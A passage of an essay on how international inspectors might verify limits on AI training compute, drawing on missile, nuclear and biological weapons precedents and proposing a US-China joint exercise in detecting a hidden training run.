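These examples suggest how an AI inspector might confirm a number without learning how a model works. But the inspectors in those examples had easier objects to count. A long-range missile is large, has one purpose and takes years to replace. A data centre can switch from answering questions to training a model within minutes, and a company can copy the finished model onto a few hard drives. Missiles also belonged to governments, whereas AI chips and models mostly belong to companies with their own commercial secrets.

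International nuclear inspectors have more experience with technology that has civilian uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency combines records of nuclear material with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. The agency learned the limits of checking declared sites after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. Inspectors can find traces of uranium on a swab, but they would have more trouble identifying computation by its heat, because other large industries also produce heat.

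The ban on biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent. It took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with a huge weapons programme. Countries negotiated for years over how to check compliance, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose company secrets and still miss violations. American AI companies could raise the same objections to a limit on training.

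James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the October meeting at Brookings that arms control was not yet a suitable model for AI. He said the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data for such talks. That is a fair description of the present and a reason to begin the research early. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026 by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western authors, examines how the two countries might develop methods that both could trust. American companies are interested too. Leading figures from the major developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo, a company that makes measuring equipment for this purpose.

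Verification could also help China buy better chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used its chips, it might replace some of its export bans with narrower rules. Beijing would then have a reason to admit inspectors even before it accepted a limit on training, though Congress would probably resist selling China better chips.

A first joint project could follow a Cold War model. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada, so that the two countries could compare their instruments. Two years later the countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. American and Chinese engineers could do something similar with a small cluster of chips. One team would hide a harmless training run among ordinary work, the other would try to find it,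 and then they would switch roles.
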